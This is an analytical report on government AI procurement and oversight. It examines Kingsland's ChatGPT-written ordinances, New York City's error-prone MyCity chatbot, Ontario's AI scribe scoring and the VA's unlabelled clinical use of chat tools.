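Staff can use a free AI tool without any purchasing review, as happened in Kingsland, Georgia. The city manager, Lee Spell, used a free ChatGPT account to draft complete ordinances and policies, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by Steven Hsieh of the publication Transformer. Hsieh obtained 1,974 sessions from Spell's account. ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and the city passed it four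 days later with only the contact details changed. Kingsland had no documented policy on AI, and nobody told the council before it voted. ChatGPT also wrote most of an ordinance on data centers that the city passed without a public hearing, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). Spell says that a person reviews every ordinance. That may be true, and neither account identifies a legal error that the model introduced. But because the city didn't buy the tool, no purchasing office had an occasion to ask how often the model gets the law wrong.

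### Why price is a poor guide to behavioral risk

A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that spending thresholds exist to "triage risk", with the dollar value marking the riskiest projects. This makes sense if the main risk is wasting money, because a city that buys a useless $500 product loses about $500. The harm from a model's behavior depends on other things:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of a harmful error per use × harm per error

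The price of an AI tool does not indicate how much harm its mistakes can do. Suppose a city benefits clerk uses a $20-a-month chat tool to draft 40 letters a day, or 10,000 over 250 working days. If 1% of them give a wrong deadline and the clerk misses the mistake, 100 residents a year receive bad information from a tool that costs the city $240. A $400,000 contract for data storage would go through every step of a formal purchase, even though a storage system does not draft letters to residents.

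Price is somewhat informative, because cities tend to spend more on systems that many departments rely on, and those are harder to leave. A low price can also make buyers less careful, because city staff see themselves as stewards of taxpayers' money and a free tool appears to save it. One employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, which could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. IT staff recognized the problem because it concerned privacy, but a wrong word in the transcript would have been much easier to miss.

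### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot for business owners is the best-documented case of an IT office running a government AI system that gave badly wrong answers. It was only partly a purchase. At the launch on October 16, 2023, chief technology officer Matt Fraser said that a city team had led the work with outside partners, and that the interface came through Microsoft and its partnership with OpenAI (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). The consulting firm Nuvalence also worked on it. The City of New York later reported that its IT office, the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), managed the technology purchases and that the small business department supported the content.

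The chatbot drew on more than 2,000 city web pages about running a business. Mayor Eric Adams argued at the launch that restricting it to these pages would ensure "accurate and correct information." The restriction keeps out errors from other sources, but it can't ensure accuracy, because a language model can still misread a page, miss the relevant one or write something that contradicts it.

**Testing before launch.** The city tested the chatbot, but the official record has few details about how. Fraser told a council hearing in September 2024 that there had been "a substantial amount of in house testing" and also "sentiment testing", in which members of the public tried the chatbot and gave their views on its look and feel, according to *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024) on the meeting-transcript site citymeetings.nyc. When city auditors later asked for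 evidence, OTI gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the summary as too thin to show whether anyone had tested for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often. Someone may have done so, but the city has not produced an error rate from before the launch or a level of error that would have stopped the launch.

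The safeguards officials described in public were mostly the ones an IT review would look for. Fraser said at the launch that the city had "containerized" whatever users typed so that nobody else could access it. A year later, he told the council that protecting residents' data had come first. On launch day, the city was still announcing plans for a process to assess AI risks, according to Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023).

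On March 29, 2024, The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It told reporters that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Quartz noted that the housing answer contradicted the city's own website on a rule in force since 2008. A tester with a list of twenty basic legal questions would very likely have caught at least one of these errors.

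At a panel that same month, small business commissioner Kevin Kim mentioned the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about refunds. He said, "That can't happen to government." Nuvalence's co-founder, Rakesh Malhotra, recalled on the same panel that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes both remarks from a recording.

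The city kept the chatbot online. An OTI spokesperson told Engadget that the site clearly marked it as a beta product and urged users to check its answers (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). The city then made the warning more prominent and told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law* reports that Adams conceded the chatbot was wrong in some areas but argued that technology has to be used in the real world to improve.

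This argument has some merit, since some errors appear only in use. But the city could have found the errors about tips and cash by testing the chatbot in an office. The city was also slow to learn from use. Days after the story, the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour when it had risen to $16, according to The Star's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (2024). OTI replaced the underlying model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 that summer. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), Fraser told the council that staff had checked every time someone asked one of the reported questions and had found very few other bad answers. The check was sensible, but it covered only the questions that journalists had already exposed.

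In December 2025 the city comptroller's auditors reported that the chatbot still gave different answers to identical questions. When they asked about a restaurant's trash, it first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer.

In a reply that the New York City Comptroller (2025) printed in full, OTI rejected the criticism, accused the auditors of relying on isolated examples, and described weekly reviews of the chatbot's answers. OTI put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%. The auditors objected that OTI had calculated this from a count of recorded prompts instead of all the questions people asked, which would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Users asked about 1,100 questions a month that summer, so on the auditors' figures roughly 80 to 170 a month did not get an accurate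 answer. That total doesn't separate refusals from false statements, although declining to discuss trash does much less damage than telling a restaurant to keep its waiters' tips.

The two sides also disagreed about complaints. Of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August, 50 gave it a thumbs-down. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfaction, while OTI put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 complaints out of 2,200 questions. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong, because people who rate an answer are often annoyed, and a business owner who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

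Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. Someone on his transition team had read the newsrooms' stories and suggested cutting it. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, less than 1% of the more than $100 million the city had spent on MyCity as a whole, so anyone who looked for risk in the most expensive projects first would have reached the chatbot late.

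MyCity is weaker evidence against purchasing than it first appears, because city staff built part of the chatbot and officials knew about the risk. The launch page carried a warning that the chatbot might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". By 2025 at the latest, officials were also reviewing answers every week. But as far as the record shows, nobody had decided in advance how many wrong answers were too many, and the people judging the chatbot worked for the office that ran it.

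### IT reviews that do ask about behavior

Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had added a separate AI review, run by IT employees. Staff who wanted an AI tool filled in a form or opened a ticket, and trained reviewers considered what could go wrong, often with a formal risk assessment. Because the review did not depend on a purchase, it could cover free and cheap tools. Some cities required more for high-risk systems, including regular monitoring after launch. Cities had also begun to add AI questions to their requests for proposals and AI terms to their contracts.

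In one of these reviews, an IT director whom the study calls Rebecca refused to buy a product after the vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". She had the authority to refuse because the city council had made AI review a required step. In other cities, reviewers could object but not decide, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

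Another city ran its AI review inside a central purchasing system that staff had used for years. An IT analyst there, called Hana in the study, was "pretty confident" that the city would catch any AI system because it would have to pass through that system. Contrary to the usual complaint, the purchasing process here is how reviewers find out about AI, which is a real advantage over a committee that waits for people to come forward. But Hana was describing an expectation, and nobody had counted the tools that got through. An employee's use of a free account in a browser would not show up, and an AI feature added to software the city already owned might not either. In one of the seven cities, an employee believed that the city had never bought any AI, while colleagues knew that it had. Johnson and colleagues also found that purchasing as centralized as in Hana's city was uncommon.

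### How far premise 2 holds

Premise 2 accurately describes what reviewers usually did in these cities in 2023 and 2024. They checked whether software was safe to connect and easy to use, and largely assumed it would do its job. Their three standard documents encouraged this, because a vendor can satisfy all of them without anyone counting the software's wrong answers. The evidence is thinner for hospitals, which the study didn't cover. The findings on cities may already be dated, because more than 150 public agencies had joined a coalition to share AI purchasing templates by March 2024, and several cities changed their practices after the interviews.

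Premise 2 is false as a claim about what purchasing and IT offices can do. Rebecca worked in an IT department and stopped a purchase because performance data was missing. Rebecca's city had a rule that required reviewers to ask about performance and let them act on the answer, and a city could write the same rule for a purchasing office. Such a rule would not help with tools that arrive free or inside an update, because reviewers don't see those unless the city also looks for AI already in use.

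## Errors that were found but counted for little: Ontario's AI scribes

Unlike the cities, Ontario checked for wrong answers when it bought AI scribes. Medical professionals read sample notes from the competing products before any were approved, and they found errors in the notes of all 20 products that the province later approved. These findings come from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a special report that Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, released on May 12.

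Ontario's Ministry of Health started the AI scribe program and pays part of the cost, and Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved vendors. Doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and other health professionals can buy from the list at a discount, or buy a scribe that isn't on it. The arrangement took effect on April 27, 2025, and runs for three years. Supply Ontario's page for buyers, *Tender-20123*, lists it under type "IT" and category "Software".

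### How vendors got onto the list

Supply Ontario designed the process in consultation with the health ministry and two organizations with clinical expertise: Ontario Health, the agency that coordinates the province's health services, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools. The auditors don't record how much say either organization had over the scoring.

In the first stage, vendors attested that their scribes met a set of requirements, including security controls and comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario's published criteria also require a scribe to produce a transcript within 30 seconds, handle diverse accents, and write detailed, high-quality notes that reflect the full visit. The agency had therefore considered what makes a good note, but to reach the next stage, a vendor only had to declare that its product complied.

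In the second stage, evaluators scored each vendor on 51 requirements worth 530 points in total. A vendor needed 371 points, or 70%, to get onto the list. One requirement tested accuracy. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated medical visits. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes offline and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was an accurate and complete summary of the visit.

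Nobody from the province watched the scribes process the recordings. The auditors point out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result, though they don't accuse any vendor of doing so. If a scribe got the drug wrong half the time, a vendor that ran the recording five times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one note with the right drug. Submitting only the best note would have made the product look better than it was.

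### What the evaluators found

Nine of the 20 approved scribes fabricated content. Some added therapy referrals or blood test orders that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Evaluators also found notes that included "no masses found" or described the patient as anxious, when nobody in the recordings had said so. A false "no masses found" could mislead the next doctor just as an invented chest examination could.

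Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These figures are shares of products, not error rates. Twenty vendors produced two notes each, for a total of 40. If nine vendors fabricated something in one or both of their notes, then between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained a fabrication, a wide range from a very small sample. The drug figure is even harder to generalize. All the vendors worked from the same recordings, so twelve of them may have made errors on the same difficult drug name, in which case the 60% would reflect the difficulty of that name more than accuracy on prescriptions in general. The results also aren't directly comparable with published error rates, which mostly count errors per sentence.

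Two notes can still reveal frequent errors. A scribe that made this kind of error in one note out of ten would have an 81% chance of producing two clean notes. None of the 20 scribes did, so either the recordings were unusually hard or errors were common in these products at the time.

### How little the errors cost a vendor

The table groups the scoring criteria, with the average scores of the 20 approved vendors.

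| Criterion | Maximum points | Average score | Average as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Privacy and legal controls, except bias | 120 | 83 | 69% |
| Security, including risk assessments and audit reports | 93 | 55 | 59% |
| Accepting the standard contract unchanged | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 43 | 91% |
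| Business, including interface, training and price | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| **Total** | **530** | **405** | **76%** |

Accuracy was worth less than 4% of the points. A vendor could earn more than twice as many by accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes, and about eight times as many by having its headquarters, ownership, partnerships and experience in the province. Price shared 28 points with the interface and the training program, so it does not explain why accuracy counted for so little.

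No criterion in the second stage had a minimum score. In the extreme case, a vendor could get zero for accuracy, bias and everything under security, which together carry 123 points, and still reach 407 with full marks on everything else. A vendor with the same zeros and average marks elsewhere would have scored 332 and failed.

The average approved vendor scored 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy. It would have passed with any accuracy score, from zero (393 in total) to a perfect 20 (413 in total), so nothing the evaluators found in its notes could have changed the decision. Accuracy might have mattered for a vendor close to the pass mark, but the published averages cover only approved vendors, so they don't show whether it kept anyone off the list.

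Ontario presence, by contrast, was worth 159 of the 530 points, and the remaining 371 were exactly the pass mark. A vendor with no presence in the province therefore needed full marks on everything else, and losing a single point for a wrong drug name would have kept it out. The same mistake would have had little effect on the chances of a vendor based in Toronto.

If Supply Ontario had swapped the two weights, giving accuracy 159 points and Ontario presence 20, the average approved vendor would have scored about 370 with the same performance, almost exactly the pass mark. A minimum accuracy score would have been stricter. If the agency had required 70% on accuracy, as it did overall, vendors would have needed 14 of the 20 points, and the average approved vendor scored 12.

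The auditors recommended both higher weights and minimum scores for security, privacy, bias and accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weights, replying that the mandatory and scored criteria already gave these matters appropriate weight. The reply has some merit, because a vendor that fails a mandatory requirement is excluded however many points it scores. But a mandatory requirement is effective only if somebody checks it, and vendors met the requirement for comprehensive notes by attesting to it. Of the vendors whose attestations the agency accepted, 17 then left out details of a patient's mental health.

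The agency did accept minimum scores for future AI purchases. This is probably the better remedy, since a vendor can't make up for a failed minimum with points for a local office. But in its written response, the agency says the purpose is to make sure "security and privacy controls are emphasized". It does not mention accuracy there, so the next competition could have a strict minimum for audit reports and none for invented findings.

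### Who knew about the errors

The Auditor General of Ontario places the clinical testing within the bidding process, and the accuracy scores in the table come from that testing. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting where Spence presented the audit, describes the testing as coming after the purchase. If that order were right, Ontario would be a case of a buyer that didn't test the tools until it was too late.

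Qualified people recorded these failures in writing during the purchasing process, before approval. If "hide" is read narrowly, this counts against the claim that treating AI as an IT purchase hides its risks. It also counts against the popular remedy of including clinicians in the process. Clinicians took part in this one, and their organizations were consulted on its design, but the scoring rule deducted only a few points when a note named the wrong drug. The clinicians had no power to reject a product, and no rule rejected one automatically.

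The evaluators saw the scribes' errors, but the doctors who bought the products had no practical way to learn of them. Supply Ontario's launch notice, *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), told clinicians that products on the list "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy". The agency's page for buyers describes the criteria and names the vendors, but does not give the accuracy scores or the evaluators' comments. A doctor who knew that a particular scribe had recorded the wrong drug in its test would presumably check the medications in every note, but had less reason to if they knew only that the province had approved the product.

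Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who study health technology and use scribes themselves, think the hallucinations drew too much attention. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, they argue that the most significant finding was how far Supply Ontario relied on vendors' own statements about security and privacy. The audit supports their argument, since 11 of the 20 approved vendors submitted no SOC 2 report or comparable outside certification, and five submitted no threat risk assessment or privacy impact assessment. The rules let vendors give a timeline for these documents instead of submitting them, and all of them declared that they had the necessary paperwork. The agency also took their word that patient data stayed in Canada. On bias, vendors described their internal processes but did not have to show test results.

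Accuracy was one of the few things Ontario tested directly, though the test was small and accuracy carried few points. Much of the security evidence consisted of vendors' promises. This complicates the idea that software buyers examine security carefully and neglect behavior. Journalists later showed that some vendor claims can be unreliable. *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* (Vescera, 2026) reported that one approved vendor's site carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist.

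### Do doctors catch the errors?

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, disputed Spence's conclusions the day the report came out. According to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, Crawford said the errors occurred only in testing, that medical practitioners always review the notes before making a decision, and that doctors using scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week.

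The remark about testing is true of the 40 notes, which described no real patient, but it doesn't show that the products made fewer errors afterwards. Clinicians had been able to buy from the list for a year by then, and the auditors mention no requirement that vendors fix the errors first. Spence replied that her own doctor had used a scribe during a recent visit, and that she had asked the doctor to check the transcript.

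Review by doctors is a more serious answer, because an error that a doctor corrects before signing harms nobody. It should work quite well for a wrong drug, since the doctor chose the right one a few minutes earlier, but less well for omissions, which were the most widespread fault in the test. Review can also miss errors that are visible in the text. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports on a patient outside Ontario who found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter, so any review that took place had missed it. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, also argue that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy.

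OntarioMD gave doctors guidelines for checking notes by hand, but the province did not require scribes to make doctors confirm that they had checked. (The auditors note that England tells its health service to use only scribes registered as medical devices.) Supply Ontario has agreed to explore a compulsory confirmation in future purchases. That would create a record, though a tired doctor could still confirm a note without checking it. More careful checking also takes time. One extra minute per note would add an hour and 40 minutes a week for a doctor with 100 weekly visits, which is a good part of the reported saving but not all of it.

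Even if every doctor checked every note perfectly, so that errors in approved products might be tolerable, the reply wouldn't explain why a buyer counting on those checks gave so little weight to how many errors doctors would have to catch.

### Harm, and the age of the tests

The audit describes no patient harmed by a scribe's note, and Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* mentions no reported harm in a program with more than 5,000 physicians. This is some evidence against widespread obvious injuries, but weak evidence about subtler harm. The auditors examined bids, scores and contracts and did not review patient records. If a false "no masses found" delayed a diagnosis by six months, the patient might well never connect the delay to the software, and a later investigator could blame the doctor who signed the note.

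Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, objected that the tests were out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), he said it was "not news" that scribes of 2024 hallucinated, and that the audit did not address current use. He is right that the tests don't show how often today's scribes err, but newer products still make mistakes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study by Fox and colleagues, published in August 2026, that ran 142 consultations through three scribes in commercial use. In one test scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace, but a scribe recorded that the splint had been applied.

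Falk's objection also doesn't address the scoring rule, which would give a wrong drug name just as little weight when scoring better products. And if scribes change as quickly as he says, an approval based on two old notes is a poor guide for a doctor choosing a scribe in 2027.

Falk's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that doctors will use this technology anyway, and that the real choice is between governing it formally and pushing them toward consumer tools that nobody manages. The audit describes an incident that supports him. In September 2024, before the list existed, an unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital where staff discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former employees. A flawed list may be safer than none, and later buyers can improve on it. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, Canada Health Infoway,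 a federally funded organization, drew on Ontario's work for a national scribe program in which an outside advisory group helped test the vendors and watched live demonstrations.

Supply Ontario told the auditors that all current scribe contracts now require a SOC 2 Type 2 security report every year, which is the clearest change to the existing contracts. Its commitments on bias tests and minimum scores apply to future purchases, and it has said only that it will consider live demonstrations. The auditors did not recommend retesting the notes every year, and neither they nor the agency mention any retest since approval. The current list runs until April 2028 and can be extended for one more year.

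## How classifying a tool decides its safeguards: chat tools at the US Veterans Health Administration

Ontario's evaluators recorded the errors they found, but at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), nobody was assigned to look for errors in at least one set of AI tools. Clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics and is the largest health system in the country, can draft a note with AI in two ways. They can let an AI scribe listen to the visit, or paste a transcript into a general-purpose chat tool and ask for a note. VA classified the scribe as high-impact AI, the US federal label for AI uses with significant effects on rights or safety, so the scribe was subject to testing and monitoring. VA did not give the chat tools that label, so clinicians could draft notes with them without those checks.

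### Who ran the rollout

VA's two chat tools are VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which it provides to all staff. Two small teams supported their clinical use: the National AI Institute, which had three staff and was part of VHA's Digital Health Office, and the chief AI officer's team in VA's IT department. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum that the inspectors published in January rather than wait for their full report, describes an "informal collaboration" between the heads of the two teams as driving VHA's AI efforts. The two heads had no formal governance relationship. Their teams wrote tip sheets, gave regular presentations on AI in health care and hosted online forums where staff traded prompts. Other VHA offices and local staff could develop or buy AI without formal approval from either team.

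VHA's National Center for Patient Safety shares oversight of patient safety programs with the quality management office. The AI teams did not coordinate with the center when they introduced the chat tools for clinical use. The center's AI lead told VA OIG that patient safety staff should be involved "even for awareness", but reported only one meeting about AI with the Digital Health Office. Further attempts at contact did not lead to a joint working group.

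VA built one of the tools itself, and the AI institute belongs to the health side of the department, so this is not purely a case of an IT purchase. But every system had to pass an IT review. "There's not a second set of rules for AI systems in the VA," Charles Worthington, then VA's chief technology and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in September 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. Like any other system, an AI system needed an "authority to operate", a formal approval based on security and privacy, before VA put veterans' data into it. FedScoop quotes Worthington as saying outside partners had to attest to the same requirements.

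### What the label requires

A second set of rules applied only to high-impact AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set them out for all federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, and officials usually call the memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on, among other things, human health and safety. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

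Once a use is labeled high-impact, the agency must test the system under realistic conditions before launch. If it can't see inside a vendor's model, it can query the model and examine the answers. It must also write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data and the possible harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must keep testing, partly to catch changes in the system or in how people use it. Users need training on that specific tool. If the use doesn't comply, the agency must stop it.

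These rules apply to each use of a tool, so the same product can be high-impact in one use and not in another. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence for their report. They used standardized, peer-reviewed prompts and checked the output against the originals. VA OIG judged this use not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for any decision. That seems right, but it also means that no single label can suit Copilot Chat, because summarizing an interview for an inspector carries different risks from drafting an entry in a patient's record.

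### Two ways to draft the same note

VA classified its Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact in 2025, after placing it in that category's predecessor in 2024. The scribe was still in a pilot, and Vought exempts small, certified pilots from the minimum safeguards, but VA applied them anyway. Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* reports that VA monitors the scribe by letting clinicians rate each note and having a national VA team audit a sample. This description deserves some caution because it comes from an employee of Abridge, which supplies a scribe to VA, and the article is sponsored and gives no error rates.

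The best evidence that staff use the chat tools for clinical work comes from an app that two VHA employees created for sharing prompts. Staff had uploaded 135 prompts, and VA OIG classed 79 of them (59%) as clinical. Of the clinical prompts, 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care and six for something else. Most of the clinical prompts therefore did roughly what the scribe does.

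The prompts are not a random sample, however. People who share prompts are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and one prompt might produce thousands of notes while another is never used again. The app shows that staff wanted to use these tools for clinical notes, but not how many notes they wrote with them, and VA couldn't measure that. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that some news coverage gave a figure of 15,000 chat tool users that isn't in the inspectors' report. The figure appears to be the sum of the active users of two online discussion sites, 10,997 and 4,835. Some people may have used both sites, and users may not have treated patients.

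| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| What the clinician supplies | A conversation with the patient | A prompt and whatever clinical information they paste in |
| Intended purpose | Clinical notes | General office work |
| Known users | About 4,000 in 2026 | More than 95,000 people signed up for VA GPT; clinical users unknown |
| High-impact label | Yes | No |
| Testing before launch | Required | Not required |
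| Who checks the notes | The clinician, plus an audit of a sample | The clinician |

The figure for the scribe comes from GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*, and the figure for VA GPT comes from MeriTalk's report on VA's 2025 inventory of AI uses. The inventory describes VA GPT as a help with administrative tasks. Under that description, its purpose is not on the list of those presumed to be high-impact, so nobody would have had to justify leaving off the high-impact label.

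VA applied the label to 215 of the 367 uses in the inventory, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*. Those 215 include the public chatbot on VA.gov, which helps veterans find information and complete tasks, but not a chatbot that drafts veterans' medical records.

### The search-engine analogy

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines. If that is true, it makes sense to leave responsibility with the user. Hospitals don't test Google before a doctor uses it to look up a rash, and the doctor decides which pages to believe.

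VA OIG called the analogy between chat tools and search engines flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool writes new text from its sources, such as a medical record entry drafted from a visit transcript.

The difference affects how easily a user can catch a mistake. A doctor who searches for a dose can see who published the page and open another one to compare. A phrase in a draft note, such as "lungs clear on both sides", has no link beside it, so the doctor has to check it against the transcript or memory. The consequences also differ, because a search result stays in the doctor's browser while a signed note goes into the record, where other clinicians act on it.

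Of the 79 clinical prompts, 73 were for drafting notes or summarizing care, which an ordinary search engine doesn't do. Comparing a chat tool to a search engine is fair for some uses, such as asking for a drug's common side effects.

### The leaders' case for speed

VA's leaders said they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to cut needless bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level."

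They had some grounds for this. Vought had ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back AI. In its AI strategy, VA (2025) made wider access to general-purpose tools its first priority and reported that VA GPT saved pilot users about 10 hours a month each at a cost of $1.25. Waiting also carries risk, since clinicians who are still typing notes at nine in the evening make mistakes even without AI. Kimberly McManus, VA's acting chief AI officer, has since argued similarly that "there is risk of not deploying technology" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*). An institute of three people could also hardly have tested every prompt that staff invented.

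After the January memorandum, VA's press secretary told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians "only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care (*VHA lacks ‘formal mechanism’ for mitigating clinical AI chatbot risks, watchdog says*). That doesn't settle whether the chat tools are high-impact, because M-25-21 allows a use to be high-impact with or without human oversight. The better argument, that a draft the doctor corrects and signs isn't "a principal basis" for anything, would apply equally to the scribe's drafts, yet VA had decided that the scribe was high-impact.

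The memorandum also fits poorly with leaving risk to users. Vought wants decisions about risk made at "the lowest appropriate level", but by trained and accountable officials, preferably those who answer for the results of the AI use. A nurse using a chat tool is not obviously such an official.

In the memorandum, Vought says that risk management should be proportionate to the risk from a system's "intended use". VA OIG leaves out "intended" when it quotes this passage, but the word helps the leaders' case. Light safeguards are easier to defend if VA meant its chat tools for office work, and a leader did tell the inspectors that the tools were not "purpose-built as clinical solutions". However, VA's training materials included instructions for clinical documentation with VA GPT, which makes it hard to argue that clinical use was unintended.

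At first, Worthington thought the memorandum still required safeguards. The day after it was published, he told colleagues that it "retains many of the same requirements as the old memo" in slimmer form, according to an email in ACLU (2025). He added that his team was still analyzing it.

It is not clear that the missing high-impact label caused the missing safeguards. VA OIG writes that VA's classification "precluded" them, which is true procedurally. But M-25-21 makes the chief AI officer responsible both for promoting AI and for the process that decides which uses are high-impact. Leaders who already thought the safeguards impractical had a reason to see the tools as search engines. With a different label, they might have had to test the tools, or they might have sought a waiver, which the memorandum allows under certain conditions.

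### An empty safety record

VHA staff report medical errors and close calls through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VHA shares with the military's Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

The result has at least three possible explanations:

- The chat tools had caused no harm and no close calls.
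- They had, but nobody recognized that AI was involved. A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a colleague's note has no way of telling that VA GPT drafted it, because VA does not label such notes.
- Somebody did recognize it, but the report left it out. The form had no category for AI, and the patient safety center's AI lead said a safety manager might file the incident by its outcome, as a medication error for instance, without identifying the tool's role.

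The missing category can't fully explain the lack of reports mentioning AI, because the inspectors searched for any mention of it. A nurse who knew that a chat tool had made a mistake could have typed that into the description. (VA OIG does not list its search terms, so a report that mentioned only "Copilot" might have been missed.) A complete absence of problems is also hard to believe, since MeriTalk counts 107 health and medical AI uses in operation or in pilots at VA, including a colonoscopy device and a model that estimates overdose risk. With that many systems in use, at least a few reports would probably mention AI. Staff therefore probably failed to recognize or record AI's role in some cases, but how much harm this conceals, if any, is unknown.

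When staff rarely mention AI in incident reports, finding no reports that mention it is weak evidence that AI-related harm is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI-drafted notes contributed to 500 harmful events in a year, staff reported a tenth of them, and each report had a 1% chance of mentioning AI. The chance that none of the 50 reports mentioned AI would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. If each report instead had a 50% chance of mentioning AI, that chance would be practically zero, so finding none would be strong evidence that there were fewer than 500 such events.

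Getting to half would take both a category on the form and a label on the notes, because staff can't report AI as a cause if they don't know it drafted the note. In 2025 the patient safety center asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the form's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. "It's very tricky," the center's AI lead told the inspectors. "We don't have the best answer yet." Without labels, VA also can't find the past notes that AI drafted and compare them with what happened to the patients.

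According to GovCIO Media's *VA Focuses on High-Impact Use Cases in AI Strategy Update*, VA says its strategy is to allow early experiments and use the lessons to inform later standards. This is a reasonable way to introduce a new technology, but it depends on a record of what went wrong.

### What VA has promised

The January memorandum had some effect before the full report came out. VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety center a seat on a subcommittee that assesses AI. The center began working with the Defense Health Agency on an AI category for the next update of the reporting system, and it plans to teach staff to recognize and report incidents involving AI.

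In its full report in June, VA OIG recommended that VHA define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permissible, consider whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to them, and include AI in its patient safety programs. VHA agreed to all three, the first only "in principle", and set a target date of April 2027 for each. It promised guidance that would require performance tests before clinical use, impact assessments, continued monitoring and training for specific uses. These requirements are close to the high-impact safeguards, although VHA did not commit to applying the high-impact label. It also promised "transparency mechanisms", which may or may not include marking notes that AI drafted.

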